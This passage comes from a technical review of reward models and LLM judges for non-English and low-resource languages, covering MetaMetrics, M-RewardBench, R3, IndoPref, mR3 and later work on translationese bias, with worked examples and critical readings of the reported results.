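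Some preferences learned from English data carry over to other languages, as Hong and colleagues' experiments with English-trained reward models showed. But those experiments provide less evidence about choices for which English speakers have no relevant preference, such as which speech level to use with an older relative. Translating English preference pairs doesn't help with these choices, because the labels still reflect what English-speaking annotators liked. The case for local data is therefore stronger for culture and style than for arithmetic or basic facts.

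The survey offers no method for the "pluralistic" part, where people who share a language disagree. Suppose 60% of Javanese users prefer replies in everyday Javanese and 40% prefer the polite Krama style, and the prompt doesn't show which group a user belongs to. A reward model trained on their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula would score the everyday reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

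If the chatbot starts out using each style half the time, ideal tuning with a drift penalty of β = 1 would make it use everyday Javanese 60% of the time, the same as the share of users who prefer it. With β = 0.1 the figure rises to 98%, and the 40% who prefer Krama would almost never get it. Collecting more pairs from the same population would not fix this, because the reward model has already learned the correct average. The developer would need to know who is asking, or let users choose the style.

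### MetaMetrics: combining several imperfect scores

The survey also warns that LLM judges may favour long answers, answers in a certain position, or answers from their own model family. BLEU, another automatic measure, can give a good translation a low score because the wording differs from the human translation. In *METAMETRICS*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2024) tried to create a better measure by combining several existing ones and using human ratings to decide how much each should count.

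The method first rescales every metric to run from 0 to 1. It then takes a weighted sum:

combined score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Here m₁ to mₙ are the rescaled scores of one text on the n metrics, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. The researchers looked for the weights that make the combined scores agree best with human ratings of the same texts. For most tasks they measured agreement with Kendall's correlation. Ignoring ties, this is the number of pairs of texts ranked in the same order by the combined score and by human ratings, minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means the combined score is no better than chance.

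In an invented example, people rate summary A best, then B, then C. Metric 1 measures overlap with the source article, and metric 2 measures fluency.

| Summary | Human rating | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| B | 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Metric 1 wrongly puts B above A, and metric 2 wrongly puts C above B. Each orders two of the three pairs correctly, which gives a correlation of 0.33. A plain average of the two metrics still puts C above B, so its correlation is also 0.33. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, all three pairs are in the right order and the correlation is 1. With only three summaries, weights that work this well may be luck. In their summarization tests, the researchers tuned the weights on 30% of their data and tested them on the rest.

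They compared two ways of tuning. One, Bayesian optimisation, tries some sets of weights, measures the agreement each set gives, and fits a statistical model that predicts the agreement for untried sets. It uses these predictions to choose the next set, balancing sets that look promising against those whose predictions are uncertain. The final weights are easy to read, and when two metrics measure nearly the same thing, the method often drops one.

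The alternative, XGBoost, replaces the weighted sum with many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Trees can capture rules that a sum can't, such as counting fluency only when a summary is accurate. They are harder to interpret, and running many metrics is slow, so the researchers repeatedly removed the least useful metric and kept the best version.

### What the tuning added

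On summaries of news articles, the best version of MetaMetrics reached a Kendall correlation of 0.447 with human ratings. The best single metric, G-Eval, which has GPT-4 score the text, reached 0.422. If there were no ties, MetaMetrics would order about 72% of pairs correctly, compared with 71% for G-Eval. The gain depended on including metrics based on language models, since MetaMetrics reached only 0.210 without them. Plain averages scored 0.151 and 0.159, but they also appear to leave out the language-model metrics. It is therefore unclear how much of the final improvement came from tuning and how much came from adding a second good metric to G-Eval.

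On the 2023 test from WMT, an annual machine translation competition, MetaMetrics had an average correlation of 0.825, level with the leading metric, XCOMET-Ensemble. A simple weighted average of the same kind of metrics scored 0.827. MetaMetrics led on some of the individual measures but not on the overall average, although Winata and colleagues write that it outperforms all the baselines, including the ensembles.

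They also used the method as a reward model by combining the scores of existing reward models. On RewardBench, which is in English, the version tuned with Bayesian optimisation scored 93.5%. The best single model in the comparison, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 94.1%. An unweighted average scored 92.5%, so most of the performance came from the models being combined rather than the tuning. About three quarters of the one-point gain from tuning came from one category, "Chat Hard", where the score rose from 83.1% to 86.2%.

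MetaMetrics is attractive for low-resource languages because a developer can tune a handful of weights with far fewer human ratings than it takes to train a new judge. In the translation test, it did about as well as XCOMET-Ensemble on Hebrew to English, a pair missing from the tuning data, which is somewhat encouraging. But Hebrew, German and Chinese all have much more text than Buginese. If every available metric scores Buginese badly in the same way, no choice of weights will correct the error, and the developer would still need Buginese speakers' ratings to detect it.

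## 2025 and 2026: reward models that judge in many languages

M-RewardBench, built by other researchers, was the first broad test of how well reward models work outside English. Winata and his co-authors then built IndoPref, an Indonesian preference dataset, and two reward models, R3 and mR3. R3 was trained in English and mR3 in 72 languages.

### The drop from English

Gureja and colleagues translated the English RewardBench pairs with Google Translate. Human reviewers then removed prompts that had several translation errors or depended on ideas specific to English. This left about 2,870 preference pairs, each in 23 languages.

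Every reward model tested did worse in other languages than in English. LLM judges lost 3% on average. Reward models that return only a number lost more than 8%, as did models tuned with DPO, which can also serve as reward models. The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, scored fairly evenly across languages, from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. Tülu 2 13B, an open model tuned with DPO, ranged from 57.5% in Persian to 73.6% in German.

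Part of the drop came from the translations. When the team used a weaker translation system, scores fell by another 1 to 3%. Google Translate makes mistakes too, so even the better scores may understate what the models can do.

Reward models also tended to do better in languages with more data, although Arabic, which has plenty, came last. Indonesian is among the least-resourced languages in the benchmark. Javanese and Sundanese are not included, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much larger the drop is in those languages.

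### What the English-trained models beat

Hong and colleagues found that reward models trained on English pairs did 3 to 4% better than those trained on pairs in the target language. To get the target-language pairs, they machine-translated 86,000 English pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, then trained two small models on each version. The result is a good reason not to translate English pairs for training, but it doesn't show how well models would do if trained on pairs that native speakers wrote and labelled.

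The English-trained models' lead also varied by task. It reached 26.7 points on Chinese reasoning tasks with one of the base models, but on Chinese chat the English-trained models scored 14.0 and 11.1 points lower than the Chinese-trained ones.

Hong and colleagues argue that training a multilingual model on English disturbs its internal representations least, so it keeps more of its existing ability in other languages. They also used the reward models to choose training pairs for chatbots. Chatbots tuned with the English reward model either did better than those tuned with the target-language one or were at most 1.5 points behind.

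### R3: a judge that follows a written rubric

An ordinary reward model might score an answer 0.65 with no indication of whether the score reflects accuracy, politeness or length. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) designed a judge whose criteria a developer can read and change. The judge takes an instruction, the user's input, one or more answers, and a rubric. It then writes its reasoning, a short explanation and a score. The score can be a grade from 1 to 5, a choice between two answers, or true or false.

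The R3 paper calls its approach "rubric-agnostic", meaning it can apply a rubric it never saw in training. For the question about river water, a developer could write a rubric that puts safety before style, and later change it without retraining the judge.

The team started with more than 4 million public examples and picked 20,000 that covered a wide range of tasks. GPT-4.1 mini wrote rubrics for the single-answer tasks that had none, and the team used templates for the rest. A strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, then judged every example and wrote out its reasoning. Two filters followed:

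- **Wrong verdicts.** The team dropped examples where DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the known label, which left about 14,000.
- **Easy examples.** They dropped those that a small model, Qwen3-4B, got right five times out of five without reasoning. About 4,000 remained.

On RM-Bench, an English test of pairwise accuracy, training on the 14,000 examples raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 74.0% to 80.6% and Qwen3-14B's from 81.5% to 84.0%. The larger R3 model matched RM-R1 (83.9%), a competing judge with 32 billion parameters. In a version of the training that used less compute, removing written reasoning reduced accuracy the most, from 83.5% to 71.2%, while removing rubrics reduced it to 76.3%.

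Anugraha and colleagues also used R3 to choose preference pairs for tuning a small Llama chatbot with DPO. The chatbot's score on WildBench, a test of realistic requests, rose from 15.7 to 23.5. Nvidia's 49-billion-parameter judge, Nemotron-Multilingual, produced almost the same result, 23.3.

### IndoPref and the dispute over translated prompts

*INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) objects that M-RewardBench's prompts were translated from English, so even a correct Indonesian version may lack the naturalness and context of something an Indonesian would write. Winata is one of the paper's four authors.

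Native speakers wrote many of IndoPref's 522 prompts from scratch and adapted others, such as the mathematics and coding tasks, from teaching materials and websites. Five language models answered each prompt. Two separate groups of native speakers rated every answer for relevance and fluency and picked a favourite. The team turned these judgements into 4,099 preference pairs. The groups' ratings agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

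The authors acknowledge that their annotators were few and came from a narrow part of the population. The dataset is also less native than their phrase "fully human-authored" suggests, because models wrote all the answers. If all five answers to a prompt sound like translated English, a reward model can't learn to prefer natural Indonesian from the resulting pairs.

Judge models score much lower on IndoPref than on M-RewardBench. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gets about 89% of M-RewardBench's Indonesian pairs right but only 72% of IndoPref's. Translation probably doesn't explain the gap, because the model also scores 90% on the English original, RewardBench. Those pairs are easy for it in both languages. IndoPref compares ordinary chatbot answers, many of which are probably close in quality.

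Gureja and colleagues had checked whether their labels still held after translation. Indonesian speakers agreed with the original label on 86.7% of a sample before the team cleaned the data, and on 95.3% afterwards. Most disagreements were on safety prompts where an annotator had chosen a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. The team treated these as annotation errors and resolved them with the annotators.

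Translation therefore seems to preserve which answer is better in most cases. Having the same pairs in every language also lets researchers measure how much a judge's performance drops from English. IndoPref doesn't allow that comparison, but it is a better test of whether a judge can handle what Indonesians actually ask. Whether translated or native pairs make better training data is still disputed, because none of these teams trained one reward model on translated pairs and another on a matching set of native ones.

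Wiyono and colleagues also translated the judge's instructions into Indonesian. GPT-4.1's score fell from 69.84% to 63.45%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's barely changed, from 74.34% to 73.90%. The pairs were the same, so the translated instructions caused GPT-4.1's drop. A developer who writes the rubric in the users' language may therefore get a worse judge.

### mR3: 100,000 examples in 72 languages

Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, extended R3's design to many languages and studied this question of instruction language systematically. They collected over 3 million public examples, including votes on chatbot answers, exam questions, mathematics, code and safety data. GPT-OSS-120B served as the teacher and judged each example in three ways:

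- with the instructions, rubric and reasoning all in English;
- with the instructions and rubric in the target language but the reasoning in English;
- with everything in the target language.

The team kept an example only if the teacher was right all three times. They then dropped the examples that a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, could solve consistently, and chose 100,000 of the remaining 441,199, favouring the hard ones. Requiring the teacher to be right all three times allows a fair comparison between the three combinations, but it probably also removes many examples in languages in which the teacher reasons badly.

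During training, the model saw the examples in order from easy to hard. On validation data, training this way raised the 4B model's Kendall correlation with the human ratings from 0.198 to 0.478. Training in random order raised it to 0.458, so the ordering accounted for only a small part of the gain.

mR3's training data covers 72 languages, but about 95% of the examples are in the 26 best-resourced ones, and 21 low-resource languages share 33 examples. Klingon has one example and Javanese has none. In most low-resource languages, mR3 therefore relies on what its base model, Qwen3, learned in its own training and on transfer from other languages.

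### How much the training helped

The 14B version of mR3 averaged 85.04% on four tests of pairwise accuracy: M-RewardBench, RewardBench, IndoPref and MM-Eval, which covers 18 languages. Its teacher, about nine times as large, averaged 84.13%. The lead was 1.99 points on IndoPref and 0.13 on M-RewardBench, but the teacher stayed slightly ahead on separate tests of knowledge, mathematics and safety. Before mR3 training, Qwen3-14B averaged 83.93%, so the training added about one point.

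Anugraha and colleagues left out proprietary judges because of the cost. On IndoPref, the 14B model scored 74.14%, about the same as the 74.34% that Wiyono and colleagues reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much stronger models have since appeared.

The authors write that their training narrows the gap between English and other languages. Their scores support this for the smallest model but not for the largest.

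| Model | M-RewardBench, before → after | RewardBench (English), before → after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 84.51 → 87.61 | 88.04 → 89.74 | 3.53 | 2.13 |
| 8B | 86.57 → 88.44 | 88.77 → 90.50 | 2.20 | 2.06 |
| 14B | 88.46 → 89.18 | 89.72 → 90.79 | 1.26 | 1.61 |

The 14B model improved on both test sets, but slightly more on the English one. Its gap grew by 0.35 points, which is within the normal variation between runs. Each gap is approximate because M-RewardBench leaves out some of the English items.

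Anugraha and colleagues credit the gains to multilingual data, and the comparison with R3 gives this some support. The 14B version of R3 trained on 4,000 examples beat its base model by 1.3 points on the English RewardBench but was 0.4 points worse on M-RewardBench. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because a 4B model trained on 10,000 of mR3's examples scored 86.1% on M-RewardBench, while the 4B version of R3, trained on 14,000 examples, scored 84.6%. But R3 also had a different teacher and mix of tasks. The mR3 results don't contradict those of Hong and colleagues, who trained on one language at a time, whereas mR3 mixes English with many others.

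### Which language should the judge reason in?

English reasoning still gave the best results after training, but target-language reasoning improved far more. The table shows accuracy for the 14B model. In the last column, the instructions and rubric are also in the target language.

| Test | English reasoning, before → after | Target-language reasoning, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| M-RewardBench | 88.5 → 89.2 | 82.5 → 87.7 |
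| Knowledge questions in Telugu, Albanian, Malayalam and Nepali | 66.4 → 67.9 | 49.4 → 64.4 |
| Mathematics in Telugu | 90.7 → 92.0 | 80.5 → 88.7 |

None of the four languages in the second row was in the training data. The model evidently learned a way of judging that transfers to languages outside that data.

Training also nearly eliminated the drop in score from using non-English instructions. Before training, translating the instructions while keeping the reasoning in English lowered the 4B model's score on M-RewardBench from 84.6% to 82.0%. After training, the two versions scored 87.3% and 87.5%. A team using mR3 can therefore write its rubric in Indonesian with little loss in performance.

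The paper attributes English's lead to the base models already being better at English. The teacher model was also weaker in other languages, and native speakers rated its English reasoning slightly above its reasoning in their own languages.

Target-language reasoning lets a Korean speaker who doesn't read English check why the judge preferred an answer. It can also avoid mistakes from translating mid-reasoning. In one Korean example, mR3's English reasoning included a guess that a vulgar insult might mean "two years", although the verdict was still right. In a Chinese example, only the Chinese reasoning mentioned a possible ethnic bias in a story.

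Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated the 14B model's reasoning from 1 to 3. When reasoning in the target language, mR3 averaged 2.78 for factual correctness and 2.67 for logic, compared with 2.06 and 2.05 for the untrained Qwen3. Seven of the languages had only one rater, including all three that were absent from the training data. Results for those three varied widely. Albanian improved a lot, and Telugu did not improve. In Javanese, scores rose from 1.3 to 2.0 on both scales, but the rater gave mR3's English reasoning 2.7. The same rater found that the translated rubrics often mixed in Indonesian.

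### Training a chatbot with mR3

Anugraha and colleagues also tuned Qwen3-30B, an open chatbot, with DPO on about 78,000 preference pairs in 69 languages. One run used the 14B mR3 as the judge, and the other used Nemotron-Multilingual. The chat scores are win rates against GPT-4.1 mini, and the other scores are accuracy.

| Test | Before tuning | Nemotron as judge | mR3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
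| Chat, 23 languages | 39.1 | 47.0 | 45.2 |
| Chat, English only | 49.1 | 56.2 | 57.3 |
| Regional and general knowledge, 44 languages | 65.0 | 66.1 | 68.8 |
| School competition mathematics, 55 languages | 60.8 | 63.4 | 65.9 |

Both judges improved the chatbot, and mR3 did better on knowledge and mathematics despite being less than a third of Nemotron's size. On chat, mR3 was slightly ahead in English but behind overall, so it must have been behind in the other 22 languages taken together. One possible reason is that about half of mR3's training examples are about safety, and only about a third are human preferences between chatbot answers.

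The chat scores are also less reliable than the others. GPT-4.1 mini chose the winner between the chatbot's answers and its own, which were always shown first. This probably lowered all three scores, but it shouldn't favour either judge.

### Later judges

Two projects from 2026 address weaknesses that remain in mR3. In *Gained In Translation*, Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026) work with judge models that are weak in the target language. They give the judge a correct English solution and ask which of two answers, in Swahili for example, is closer to it. They trained a 7B model in 18 languages using both this judge and automatic checks of the final answer. Its average accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 57.8% using the automatic checks alone.

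All the gain came from mathematics, and scores on reading and general knowledge fell slightly. The method also needs a reference answer that is right in every language, so it suits algebra but not matters such as Javanese speech levels.

The other weakness is a bias toward translated text. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured it by giving GPT-4o pairs of texts in 30 languages, each pair a human-written text and a machine-translated version of it, and counting how often GPT-4o chose the machine-translated version whichever came first. The bias was small in well-resourced languages and much stronger in low-resource ones.

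This bias matters for the dispute over translated data. A benchmark like M-RewardBench doesn't reveal it, because both answers in a pair are translations and neither has an advantage. The bias appears when a judge has to choose between natural Javanese and Javanese that reads like English.

Zhang and colleagues trained their own judge on mR3's data and added a mechanism that separates signs of translation from the information the judge uses to judge. They report that this substantially reduces the bias and improves accuracy on multilingual benchmarks.

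New tests still rely on translation. *Lost in Translation* (2026), for instance, translates an English benchmark for judges of images and text into 25 languages. Low-resource languages remain a small part of the research. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews 33 papers that use LLM judges in multilingual settings. Only eight of them draw at least half their languages from low-resource ones. If Indonesian, Thai and similar languages don't count as low-resource, 20 of the 33 papers include no low-resource languages.

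*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends validating both the judge and the prompting strategy separately in each language before relying on them.
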